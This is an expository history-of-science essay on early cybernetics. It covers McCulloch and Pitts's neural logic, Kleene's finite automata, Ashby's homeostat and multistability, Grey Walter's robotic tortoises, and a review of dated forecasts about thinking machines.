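No single neuron of this kind can compute "A or B but not both". If A alone is enough to fire it and B alone is enough, then both together will fire it too. Three neurons can do it:

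- C has threshold 1. A excites it and B inhibits it.
- D has threshold 1. B excites it and A inhibits it.
- E has threshold 1. C and D both excite it.

| A at t | B at t | C at t + 1 | D at t + 1 | E at t + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same recipe works in general. Each input pattern to which the net should respond gets its own neuron. The inputs that fire in the pattern excite this neuron, the inputs that stay silent inhibit it, and its threshold is the number of inputs that fire. All the pattern neurons then excite one last neuron with threshold 1. If the condition refers to earlier moments, relay neurons can each delay a pulse by one step. Two inputs watched over three moments have 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, so the recipe never needs more than 63 pattern neurons.

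A neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's nets cannot fire unless something excites it, so no neuron can signal "neither A nor B" by firing. Nets without loops can therefore realise every logical expression about a fixed stretch of the recent past, provided the expression is false when all the inputs are silent, but no others. The proof also shows how to build the nets. Von Neumann drew on this method for his computer design, and engineers still design digital circuits in much the same way.

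McCulloch and Pitts intended the technique for use in psychology, and their example was an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin only briefly can feel hot, while one that stays feels cold. In their net, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor has fired once and then stopped. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor has fired twice in a row. This net reproduces the illusion, but many others would too, and McCulloch and Pitts did not claim to have found the one in the skin and spinal cord. Their method shows how a nervous system *could* produce a behaviour that has been described exactly.

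### Loops and memory

In a net without loops, an input has no effect after a fixed number of steps. A neuron M that excites itself can keep a lasting record of another neuron N that also excites it. If M has threshold 1, it fires at every step after N first fires, and so records that N fired at some time in the past. If M has threshold 2 and is already firing at the start, it keeps firing only while N fires at every step, and so records that N has never failed to fire. In a ring of three neurons with one pulse circulating, each neuron fires at every third step, which gives the net a clock.

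These examples are close to ones that the logician Stephen Kleene worked out in summer 1951 for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation serving the US Air Force. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, Kleene (1951) imagined Solomon Grundy burning his hand on a stove on Monday to show why an animal needs loops. Without loops, one chain of neurons would have to carry the warning to Tuesday, a longer one to Wednesday, and so on. At half a millisecond per step, keeping a memory from age 10 to age 60 would take a chain of more than a trillion neurons, far more than a brain has.

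The state of neuron M shows that N fired, but not when. Similarly, when a neuron that computes "A or B" fires, its firing doesn't show which of the two fired. One can therefore work out a net's future from its complete present state, but not its past. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that a psychiatrist never needs a patient's history to predict how an illness will go. This is true only if the psychiatrist can observe every neuron. Otherwise, the history is some of the best evidence about the present state.

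A fixed network with loops can reproduce the effects of learning. If a synapse starts to work only after two neurons have fired together, for example, a loop that records the coincidence can have the same effect without any change to the network. But McCulloch and Pitts added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took real learning to be a lasting physical change rather than a pulse that circulates in a loop for years, because what people learn survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

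### Nets and Turing machines

Ten neurons, each firing or silent, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 different histories of input, however they are wired. A net is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no external memory, whereas a Turing machine also has an unlimited tape.

In one short paragraph, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943) claims that a net with a tape, and the means to read and move it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can, while a net alone can compute only some of them. McCulloch and Pitts called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. The claim is plausible because a net can carry out any finite table of rules and the tape supplies unlimited memory. The paragraph also wrongly lists Kleene's "primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's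 definition of computability. A Turing machine can compute some functions that are not primitive recursive.

Kleene published the missing theory in 1956. He admired the paper but found its treatment of loops obscure. He also found an apparent counterexample to one of its formulas, a small net whose output depends on whether two neurons were firing at the start, while the formula seemed to allow for only one. This discouraged him from trying to decipher the rest, so he started afresh.

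Kleene asked which events a net can detect, where an event is any property of the whole history of its inputs. His answer was the "regular" events, which are built from patterns of fixed length by three operations: one event or another happens, one event follows another, or an event repeats any number of times. He proved that for every regular event there is a net that detects it, and that no finite automaton can detect any other event. Nets of idealised neurons can therefore control any behaviour that any other finite digital machine can control.

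He also gave an example of a task that no net can do. At every step, the net must indicate whether its one input has so far fired at exactly the square-numbered times, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After the firing at time s², the next is due at (s + 1)², so the net must keep giving a positive output through 2s silent steps. During silence, each state determines the next. If there are more silent steps than states, some state must recur, and the net then repeats the same cycle of states for as long as the silence lasts. Every state in that cycle gives a positive output, so the output stays positive even if the firing at (s + 1)² never comes. A net of ten neurons has 1,024 possible states, so it must fail by the gap after 513², which has 1,026 silent steps. A Turing machine can do the task because it can keep count on its tape.

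How much this limit matters is debatable. Rabin and Scott, who developed the theory of finite automata further, thought these automata approximated physical machines better than Turing machines do, and doubted that the Turing machine's extra power had much practical use. A brain is finite too, and a person with pencil and paper has something like a tape. But the limit does affect what McCulloch and Pitts can be said to have proved. Many later writers have credited them with proving that nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini traces this mistake to a 1948 letter in which McCulloch wrote, without mentioning the tape, that such nets "can compute any computable number".

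Sources also conflict on whether McCulloch and Pitts knew Turing's work. Jerome Lettvin, Pitts's best friend, lived with him in McCulloch's house for about a year around the time of the collaboration. Lettvin wrote in 1989 that neither man had known Turing's paper, but McCulloch said at the Hixon Symposium in 1948 that reading it had led him in the right direction. Lettvin was wrong, because the 1943 paper refers to "a Turing machine" and to "the Turing definition of computability". His mistake is understandable, since the paper's reference list has only three works, all on logic and none by Turing. The only evidence of how closely either man had read Turing by then is McCulloch's own statement five years later.

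### From the theorem to the mind

McCulloch and Pitts proved their theorem for idealised neurons, but they turned to people in the last part of the 1943 paper. They claimed that a full specification of a person's net would give psychology everything it could ever achieve. They argued that purposes come from feedback and ideas from logic, and called both "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology". The physiologist Charles Sherrington had written a few years earlier that mind "goes more ghostly than a ghost", and McCulloch and Pitts replied that it no longer does so in such nets.

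To get from the theorem to this conclusion one needs something like the following argument:

1. At each moment, each neuron in the brain either fires or does not.
2. A pulse is a proposition. It asserts that whatever normally sets the neuron off has just happened.
3. The wiring relates these propositions to one another as logic relates sentences.
4. The smallest mental event is the activity of one neuron, and every idea and sensation consists of such activity.
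5. So a description of the net explains how a mind has ideas and draws conclusions from them.

Neurons do, roughly, either fire or not fire, but a brain has no common clock, and not everything important in it is a pulse. Kleene gave the example of breathing, which a person can control deliberately through nerves. Most of the time, though, it depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which varies smoothly. He expected digital circuits to be able to approximate such controls, so this premise probably needs to be revised rather than abandoned.

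The premise that a pulse is a proposition is much weaker. A sentence such as "neuron 3 fired at noon" can describe a pulse, but a sentence can also describe what a light switch does. McCulloch and Pitts needed the pulse itself to be *about* something, and their only account of this was that it is about its cause. Their own example of an illusion shows the difficulty. The heat neuron fires after either heat or a brief touch of cold. If its pulse means whatever causes it, it means "heat or brief cold", which is true when the cold object touches the skin, so there is no illusion. There is an illusion only if the pulse means "heat", and nothing in the wiring determines that meaning. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never explained how a mental state comes to have its content, and that writers on computational theories of mind took up the question explicitly only in the late 1960s.

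The theorem establishes the correspondence between wiring and logic, given the five assumptions. But the paper offers no evidence that the smallest mental event, which McCulloch called a psychon, is the activity of one neuron. McCulloch had believed in psychons before he connected them with neurons. Kleene, who had no stake in psychology, thought it biologically implausible that anything important would depend on a single neuron.

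Piccinini argues that McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons until logic could describe them, then took this description as a sign that neurons have thoughts. McCulloch came close to saying so in May 1943, when he told a meeting of psychiatrists that systems like our nervous system "necessarily" show ideas and purposes. Piccinini expects most readers to find the inference from logic to thought fallacious, and it is hard to disagree. He also finds it ironic that later writers cited the theory as evidence that the brain computes, when McCulloch and Pitts had chosen their assumptions so that the mathematics of computation would apply.

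Even if one grants every premise, the conclusion is about a net that nobody had seen. The paper itself stresses that one cannot infer the net from behaviour, because indefinitely many nets behave alike and only one of them is real. As a theory of the brain, it fell well short of its closing claims. It was stronger as an argument about what machines can do. If somebody can specify exactly, in finite terms, how a machine should respond to its inputs, then a machine exists that responds that way. Von Neumann later centred his criticism on the difficulty of giving such an exact specification.

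McCulloch seems to have known that the model was biologically unrealistic. Lettvin wrote that McCulloch knew the calculus was "not even a caricature of any existing nervous process", and had made this clear at the time. By Lettvin's account, McCulloch was proud of it as a possible assembly of neurons, and thought this a greater achievement than a true description of a particular circuit. Lettvin had misremembered events involving Turing, so his account needs support, and other sources provide some. The 1943 paper contains the disclaimer about learning, and McCulloch later said that he and Pitts had deliberately made their neurons "as impoverished as possible". In a 1943 letter he wrote that they had left out the malfunctions of the nervous system because those would lead to a theory of error, and he wanted a theory of knowledge. These statements do not make the paper's closing section any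 more cautious, but they suggest that McCulloch thought one could explain the mind without describing neurons accurately.

Physiologists mostly ignored the theory, which dismayed Lettvin. Piccinini's explanation is that it made no predictions they could test in a laboratory. Its audience was mainly mathematicians and engineers, including Wiener and von Neumann.

### Recognising a shape wherever it appears

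At the first Macy conference, Klüver had challenged the others to explain how the brain recognises a shape. The 1943 method helps little with this, because a square casts a different pattern on the retina whenever it moves or comes closer, and the method would need a separate neuron for each pattern. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch (1947) looked for a method that needed fewer neurons, and this time they named the parts of the brain that might carry it out.

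Let φ be the pattern of firing on a sheet of neurons. Let G be a group of N transformations that leave the shape the same, such as sliding it about, and let f be any measurement that turns a pattern into a number. The brain applies every transformation to the pattern, measures each result and takes the average:

a = (1/N) · Σ f(Tφ), summed over every T in G

The average is the same wherever the shape first appeared, because from any starting position the transformations produce the same set of patterns. Only their order differs, which does not affect an average.

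For example, four neurons could form a ring, so that sliding a pattern never pushes it off the end. The function f is 1 if the neurons in the first and second places both fire, and 0 otherwise.

| Pattern | The pattern in all four positions | f for each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼ |
| 0110 | 0110, 0011, 1001, 1100 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼ |
| 1010 | 1010, 0101, 1010, 0101 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

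The average shows whether two neighbours are firing together, wherever they are. It is 0 for both 1010 and 1000, so a brain would need several different measurements to identify a shape fully.

"How We Know Universals," a 1947 paper by Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, explained how the brain could recognize a chord in any key. Position along the auditory cortex corresponds to pitch, and octaves take up equal distances, as on a piano. Playing a chord in a higher key therefore shifts the whole pattern of activity along the cortex, and the average over all such shifts depends only on the chord.

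A separate copy of the sheet and the measuring circuit for every transformation would take too many neurons. Pitts and McCulloch therefore proposed that the brain sends the transformed patterns one after another to a single measuring circuit. A wave of excitation would sweep up and down through the layers of the cortex and let each layer respond in turn. They identified this wave with the alpha rhythm, a regular electrical oscillation that physiologists already knew. This arrangement would save space but take more time.

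They described a second method, which uses feedback. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, computes the centre of gravity of the light in the visual field, and the eye muscles turn the eyes until that centre is straight ahead. A square then ends up in the same place on the retina wherever it first appears in view.

Pitts and McCulloch had some evidence for their account of the colliculus. Julia Apter had put strychnine, which makes neurons over-excitable, on single points of the colliculus in cats. When she then flashed a diffuse light, the cat's gaze shifted to a point in the visual field that nearly coincided with the one whose image normally reaches the treated spot. The result fits the theory, but it would fit any scheme in which each point of the colliculus has its own direction of gaze. Testing for a centre of gravity would require treating several points at once. On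 one version of the theory, the gaze should then fall inside the polygon formed by the corresponding points in the visual field. Pitts and McCulloch stated this prediction but had no results. They also had no experiment that tested whether the alpha rhythm scans the cortex.

Still, the 1947 paper offered a better theory of the brain than its predecessor because it could be proved wrong. Pitts and McCulloch had also stopped assuming perfect wiring. Since genes could fix the layout of a brain only statistically, they wanted nets that would keep working despite small errors in thresholds and connections. They also warned that the brain's representation of a thing need not look like the thing, any more than a man's name looks like his face.

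### The frog's eye

Twelve years later, McCulloch and Pitts published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) with Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. In this experiment, they recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve and looked for the kind of stimulus that made each fibre most active. They then varied everything else about that stimulus to find out which aspect of it mattered.

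Physiologists had known for some twenty years that each fibre collects signals from many light receptors over a fair-sized patch of the retina. One might have expected it to report how bright its patch was. For the most part, what excited the fibres was the pattern of light and dark within the patch, whatever the general level of illumination. There were four types:

- Contrast detectors respond to a sharp edge that moves into the patch, and go on firing if it stays there.
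- Convexity detectors respond to a small dark object with a curved edge, especially a moving one.
- Moving-edge detectors respond to any edge while it is moving across the patch.
- Dimming detectors respond when the light falls.

A fly can fairly be described as a small, dark, moving thing. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog on land hunts by sight but does not move its eyes to follow prey as people do. The frog therefore cannot pick out its food by the eye-centring method of 1947.

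"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959) reported a result that fit poorly with the 1943 picture, in which the senses supply simple facts and a network of neurons reasons from them. The frog's eye does much of the work of detecting a fly before any signal reaches the brain. If each fibre signalled only one point of light, the brain would have to infer the fly from thousands of signals. The eye compares brightness across a patch of the image, and because brightness varies smoothly, two-valued logic is not the natural way to describe the comparison.

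The experiment did not refute the theorem, since a large enough net of idealised neurons could imitate the frog's retina, or one that detected triangles, as closely as one liked. In one respect the results supported McCulloch, who had always held that a neuron's pulse stands for the stimulus that normally causes it. Lettvin and colleagues had identified that stimulus fairly precisely for certain fibres, but they did so by showing things to frogs, without direct use of the logical calculus. Piccinini observes that McCulloch and Pitts did not use their 1943 theory directly in any of their later laboratory work.

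## Learning explained as a search for stability

McCulloch and Pitts gave their 1943 nets fixed wiring and left open how a brain acquires the right wiring. Ashby's answer, the cyberneticians' third claim, was that a brain can find it without a designer by changing its own connections at random until the animal is out of danger.

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, or crouch and stalk them. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could improve like this without outside correction. This is difficult to explain because no nerve cell's activity is right or wrong in itself. For example, a train driver may close the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he moves to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it,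 and the nerve impulses that would have stopped the train at a red light now speed it up.

Ashby treated adaptation as a kind of stability. An animal has a few essential variables, such as its temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive. Its behaviour is adapted if it keeps them within those limits. Ashby considered the animal and its environment one system, because a movement that is safe in one place may be fatal in another.

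An ultrastable system also contains many switches that jump to new settings when an important variable nears its limit. Each jump changes how the parts act on one another. If the new arrangement also drives a variable toward its limit, another jump follows. Once an arrangement keeps the variables within their limits, the jumps stop, so that arrangement lasts. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch described the process as "internal switching until the system manages to straighten out its performance".

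An ordinary automatic pilot is stable but not ultrastable. If a mechanic connects it the wrong way round, it turns a small roll into a larger one and never corrects the error. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll reached the limit, it would try other connections.

### The homeostat

Ashby began building the homeostat in 1946, although Turing suggested in a letter that he simulate it on a computer instead. According to Malapi-Nelson, Ashby worked on it in his spare time, partly at home and partly in a storage area at his hospital, and used switches from Royal Air Force bomb-control gear.

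The machine had four similar units. Each measured how far a pivoted magnet on top of it had turned from its central position, and they worked together as follows:

1. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position, and the unit produced a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre.
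2. The current went to the other three units, where it passed through coils and pushed on their magnets.
3. Before it reached each coil, it passed through components that set its direction and strength.
4. In each unit, a rotary switch called a uniselector determined which components were in use. It had 25 positions, and Ashby had taken their values from a published table of random numbers.
5. If the magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the uniselector moved on. It kept moving, one position every two or three seconds, until the magnet came back.

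The four uniselectors had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Trying them all would have taken nine to fourteen days, but a small machine usually has many settings that work. When a combination worked, the magnets settled at the centre and returned there if pushed. Otherwise, each movement caused a larger one until a magnet reached its limit.

The simplest test used one unit that fed its output back to itself. When Ashby reversed the connection by hand, the feedback became positive and the magnet swung to its limit. The uniselector then moved one position, which happened to restore negative feedback. When he reversed the connection again, three new positions failed before the fourth worked.

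Ashby also linked three units in a ring. Unit 1 pushed unit 2 in the same direction as its own movement, unit 2 did the same to unit 3, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 in the opposite direction. A disturbance therefore came back reversed, and the ring was stable. Ashby then reversed the link from unit 2 to unit 3. Disturbances now came back in their original direction and grew, until the uniselector reversed the link from unit 1 to unit 2, which cancelled out Ashby's change and made the ring stable again.

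In another test, Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. Nobody had thought of this complication when the machine was built. It made the machine unstable, and the uniselectors changed settings until the machine was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings had depended on it.

### Whether the homeostat learned anything

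Ashby presented the homeostat to the Macy group on 20 March 1952, and several members doubted that it resembled an animal. Bigelow said that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The zoologist George Hutchinson did not think that invertebrates search as the homeostat does, and pointed out that an ant looking for sugar does not show the machine's fluttering oscillation. Ashby replied that biologists had repeatedly described animals, even single-celled ones, trying things at random in difficult situations.

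Henry Quastler, a radiologist, assumed Ashby did not mean that random search was the only way an organism finds a favourable condition. Ashby answered that he knew of no other way. He was overstating his case, because coughing clears the windpipe without any search, and his own book had set such reflexes aside as inborn mechanisms that natural selection had perfected.

Bigelow also asked why finding a solution should count as learning. He pointed out that if somebody keeps banging a box with a hole in the bottom, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall out. Pitts thought the homeostat was "a bit better than that". The zoologist J. Z. Young objected that learning leaves a system with different properties, and that the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow agreed that it does, and Ashby said the homeostat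 did too.

By the end of the discussion, Pitts was willing to call Ashby's homeostat a learning device, and McCulloch compared it with Shannon's mechanical mouse, which could learn one maze. In Malapi-Nelson's view, the group had little choice but to accept this, because Bigelow and his colleagues had defined behaviour in 1943 by inputs and outputs alone.

Ashby was right to disagree with Young, since a uniselector's move to a new position is a lasting change. But Ashby's own book contains a better objection than any of these, which is that a homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another has to start from scratch when it returns to the first. By contrast, a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. The homeostat's success is also all or nothing, whereas a puppy learning to walk gets steadier day by day.

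Ashby pointed to animals that seem to search in the same way. The psychologist Mowrer had put a rat on an electrified grill with a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, squealed and bit the grill until it happened to press the pedal, and after the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby argued that an ultrastable system would go through the same changes. But the rat seems to have needed several successes to learn this, while a homeostat keeps the first arrangement that works.

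Ashby also counted some of the homeostat's failures in its favour. It could not avoid a danger that came without warning, and animals likewise fall into traps and eat tasteless poisons. This is weak support, because any creature or machine that learns only from its own mistakes would fail in the same ways.

### Why random search fails in a large system

A machine of four units shows little about a brain, which Ashby took to have about ten billion nerve cells. He therefore calculated how the search time grows with the number of parts. Suppose a system has *N* parts and each part has a chance *p* of reaching a stable state in any second. If every part affects every other, they must all reach a stable state in the same second, which has a chance of *p*ᴺ, so the average wait is 1/*p*ᴺ seconds. If each part can keep its stable state while the next one searches, the average wait is 1/*p* seconds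 for each part, or *N*/*p* seconds altogether.

For 1,000 parts and a chance of one half, the waits are:

| How the parts settle | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | About 11 seconds |

Ashby's book gives about 8 minutes for the middle case because he divided 1,000 by 2 instead of by one half. It gives half a second for the last case, which also ignores the wait for the slowest part. These errors don't affect his conclusion. A crystal could never form if all its molecules had to fall into place together, but it grows easily because each molecule can join independently of those still in solution.

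The same difficulty arises for a small machine that needs a single setting to suit many environments. Suppose one setting in ten suits any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes more than three billion centuries.

The figure of 2,000 seconds holds only if later changes don't undo earlier successes. A brain therefore cannot be a giant homeostat in which everything affects everything else, but neither can it be a thousand separate machines, because some activities have to be coordinated. For example, the tongue must keep out of the way of the teeth.

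Ashby concluded that a brain needs parts that work independently for a time and join when a task requires it. Variables that often stay constant would allow this, because a variable passes on no change while it is constant and so temporarily separates the parts it connects. A learner driver, for example, may steer towards the pavement when he tries to change gear, but later he can change gear without affecting the steering. Ashby called a collection of loosely joined ultrastable systems "multistable".

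The environment has to divide up in much the same way. At the Macy meeting, Bigelow objected that no environment is made of independent parts. Ashby replied that he meant parts that are only temporarily separable. He added that there could be no proper theory of the brain without a theory of the environment. His calculation supports this claim, because the search time depends on how the problem divides as well as on the machine.

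Ashby's argument was weaker where he treated stability as almost inevitable. The 1960 edition of his book claimed that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states without ever settling, but says that Ashby "really was on to something".

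### DAMS

Ashby tried to build a multistable machine, which he called DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". It had 100 electronic valves connected at random. His index to his notebooks, which ashby.info's *Other Index 4* reproduces, records years of difficulty. He tried various patterns of connection and altered the machine to give it more resting states. He also found that its neon lamps, which jump between dark and lit, did not work as replacements for the homeostat's relays.

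Ashby concluded in one entry that DAMS was "too small to show multistability". He neglected the machine from March 1953 until August 1956, and wrote in a later entry that "an ignoramus" had built it. The notes for a second version, in ashby.info's *Other Index 4½*, include a plan to invent a game that would demonstrate its strengths.

This failure left Ashby without a working machine to support generalizing from four units to a brain. It does not refute the idea of a multistable brain, since 100 valves may have been too few.

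### A machine that could outplay its designer

A common argument against intelligent machines was that a machine can do only what its designer put into it. Ashby answered it in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, also lists a short talk on the subject at that year's Macy conference. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the designer has to specify every good move, the machine's play is limited by what he knows.
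2. He can instead give it a source of random variations and a test, such as whether it won.
3. Random variation will sometimes produce play that he would never have thought of.
4. The machine can keep what wins and drop what loses.
5. So it can come to play better than he does.

Natural selection is a precedent, because it produced human chess players without any knowledge of chess built into it. The homeostat is also a precedent, on a small scale, since it adapted to the glass fibre although Ashby had not designed it to do so.

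The argument is sound as a claim about what is possible, but Ashby's own calculation shows how long the process might take. If winning requires 40 good moves and one random move in ten is good, a machine that can test only whole games would need about 10⁴⁰ of them. A machine that could test each move separately would need about 400 trials, but losing a chess game often doesn't reveal which move was responsible.

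Ashby's 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", extended the argument to problems in general. He treated intelligence as the power to select appropriately, so solving a problem meant picking a right answer from many possible ones. Just as an engine lets a man move more than his muscles could, a man might choose a test for good answers and leave a machine to find one that passes. Picking one answer from a million takes about 20 of Wiener's two-way decisions. If the man can specify the test in five, the machine supplies the other 15 or so.

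How much this helps depends on how hard the test is to specify. A summary in Ashby's notebooks, on ashby.info, reads: "Briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself." If that were always true, nobody could amplify intelligence this way. It is false in chess, because the rule for checkmate takes only a few lines to state, while forcing checkmate against a good player takes great skill.

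### Grey Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter wanted to find out how simple a mechanism could produce apparently complex behaviour. His tortoises, which he built from 1949 onwards, used war-surplus parts and bits of old alarm clocks. Each had two valves, two relays and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. Boden compares the circuit to a nervous system of only two neurons. A light-sensitive cell turned with the steering, and its reading determined the speed of the motors:

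| Light | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off |
| Strong | Full speed | Half speed |

In the dark, the tortoise wandered and scanned. When the cell detected a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards it. If the light became too strong, the steering started again and the tortoise turned away. When the shell touched an obstacle, it closed a switch that made the tortoise back off.

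These few rules produced behaviour that looked much more complex. A tortoise did not get stuck between two equally bright lights, because its scanning cell detected one before the other. It also carried a small lamp, so it approached its reflection in a mirror, bumped into the glass, backed away and approached again. Two tortoises behaved the same way towards each other.

A tortoise could also find its way round an obstacle to reach a light, although it did not plan a route. A controller that only reduces its distance from a goal cannot get round an obstacle in this way. In a manuscript from about 1961, Grey Walter explained the tortoise's ability by four reflexes, some of which overrode others.

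One tortoise, Elsie, delighted visitors to the Festival of Britain in 1951. The publicity put off some scientists, including members of the Ratio Club. Most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys until robot builders took up similar ideas in the late 1980s.

The basic tortoise did not learn, because its circuit stayed the same however often it hit the same chair. Grey Walter built a separate learning circuit, CORA, modelled on Pavlov's experiments with dogs. If one signal repeatedly came just before another that already caused a response, CORA eventually gave the same response to the first signal alone. It lost this learned response unless the two signals were occasionally paired again.

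CORA stayed on the workbench, but Grey Walter connected it to the circuitry of a moving tortoise. With a sound sensor, a tortoise could learn to come to a whistle that had often preceded a flash of light. CORA could attach a new signal to an old response, but unlike the homeostat, it could not search for a new response.

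## What the leaders predicted, and when

No contemporary statement by Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch or Pitts has turned up to support the common story that the founders of cybernetics gave themselves only a few years to explain the brain. The Princeton letters that historians have quoted, McCulloch and Pitts's 1946 forecast and McCulloch's 1953 summing-up give no date for a full theory of the brain. Apart from Turing's figures, the clearest dated forecasts from the wider circle came from I. J. Good, a mathematician in the Ratio Club, who was predicting machines rather than a theory of the brain.

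The surviving statements include dated forecasts, undated claims, journalists' reports and later recollections. A dated forecast can be checked once the date has passed, but an undated claim has no deadline by which it must come true. Journalists' reports may contain the journalists' own words, and recollections come from people who already knew what had happened.

| Who and when | Audience | What would happen | Time allowed | Kind of evidence |
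|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1945 | Rosenblueth, by letter | Engineering and neurology would form one permanent research programme | None | Undated claim |
| McCulloch and Pitts, 1946 | A scientific conference | Experiments would give "a more useful working knowledge" of the physiology behind psychology | None | Undated claim |
| Ashby, 1949 | Readers of *Radio-Electronics* | A machine like the homeostat would learn chess from its mistakes | None | Undated claim |
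| Wiener, 1950 | Readers of *Time* | Artificial brains would run wholly automatic factories | "Soon" | Journalist's report |
| Good, 1959 | Readers of a report | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | Dated forecast |
| Good, 1962 | Not recorded | Machines would design better machines, and science would advance explosively | By 1978 | Dated forecast |
| Good, 1965 | Scientists and engineers | A machine far beyond any human intellect | By 2000, "more probable than not" | Dated forecast |
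| Good, 1970 | Not recorded | The same | About 1994, give or take 10 years | Dated forecast |
| Lettvin, 1989, on the early 1950s | Readers of a book about McCulloch | A science of mind and brain | "Always in the offing" | Later recollection |

### Plans without dates

The group was planning its future at the Princeton meeting of January 1945, so any timetable would probably have come up there. No minutes survive, but Sugimoto quotes the letter that Wiener wrote to Rosenblueth on 24 January. Wiener reported that everyone now believed the engineering and the neurology were essentially one subject, and that they should turn these ideas into a permanent programme of research. He gave no estimate of how long anything would take, but the plan for a permanent programme suggests that they did not expect to finish soon.

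McCulloch and Pitts's *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, from a New York conference in 1946, sets out a series of experiments. The experimenter would isolate a piece of cortex, feed equal electrical pulses into one point at random intervals, and record what arrived at several distant points. Correlating these records over time would show roughly how many junctions lay between two points and how often the neurons formed closed loops of two, three or more. McCulloch and Pitts proposed to start with the visual cortex and then move on to the association areas.

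They acknowledged that this would establish little. A net can be random in infinitely many ways, and although the measurements would rule out infinitely many of them, infinitely many would remain. McCulloch made the same point about science in general with a series of numbers. Somebody who sees 1, 2, 3 may expect 4. If the next number is 5, he may decide that the series is the primes and expect 7, and if 8 comes instead, he has to think of another rule. No finite run of numbers can establish which rule is correct. McCulloch concluded that science cannot hope for a complete system of true propositions about how the world works, which suggests that he did not expect to complete a theory of the brain.

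The work also went slowly. In 1951, five years after the forecast, Pitts was still looking for someone to carry out its first step. Lettvin recalls in *Warren and Walter* that Pitts tried that year to get him to do such an experiment, on a slab of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain but with its blood supply intact. Lettvin thought it technically difficult and "a computational nightmare".

Other statements from these years describe an aim or draw a comparison. In a 1948 article with the same title as his book, Wiener wanted a theory that would cover the entire field of control and communication in machines and living things. McCulloch (1949), in *The Brain Computing Machine*, told electrical engineers that the brain resembles a digital computer with ten billion relays, and that some of its disorders come from relays running at the wrong voltage. He was describing the human brain, though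 an engineer who read this might well have concluded that somebody would soon build one.

Ashby also wrote for a popular audience. In his March 1949 article "The Electronic Brain", he imagined a homeostat playing chess, according to CatalogIt's summary. It would start with random moves, learn from the results to avoid illegal ones, and then learn to avoid lines of play that lose quickly. The summary includes no predicted date for such a player, and Ashby's later calculations showed how long this kind of search might take. He could be modest in private, writing in his journal that September that the new Ratio Club intended "just to talk until we can reach some understanding", as quoted by Husbands and Holland.

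Most of the public argument was about whether a thinking machine was possible. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, studied talks on BBC radio in the decade after the war and found no speaker who seriously called the existing computers brain-like. The speakers disagreed about whether such machines could ever behave like brains. Donald MacKay, a physicist in the Ratio Club, told listeners in June 1950 that a digital computer has no opinions or purposes of its own. He then described a different sort of machine, with electrical gates whose thresholds would fluctuate at random, so that one could predict its reactions only as probabilities. He thought this machine would imitate people more convincingly, but he gave no date for it.

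Claims that something is possible are easily mistaken for predictions that it will happen. In *Cybernetics and neural systems*, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics now credits von Neumann with having predicted that a computer could simulate the brain's cognitive processes. Someone could believe such a simulation is possible and still expect it to take centuries, and von Neumann's 1946 letter to Wiener was pessimistic about the prospects. The boldest claims in McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper are also about what is possible, since they depend on a full specification of a person's neural net and the paper does not predict when anyone would have one.

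### What the press reported

Jones notes that British newspapers began calling computers "brains" in 1946, when the National Physical Laboratory announced its plan for one. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, encouraged the comparison on the radio, saying he hoped the British machine would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones. A month later the mathematician Douglas Hartree objected to the term "electronic brain", because a programmer has to work out in advance every course the machine might take.

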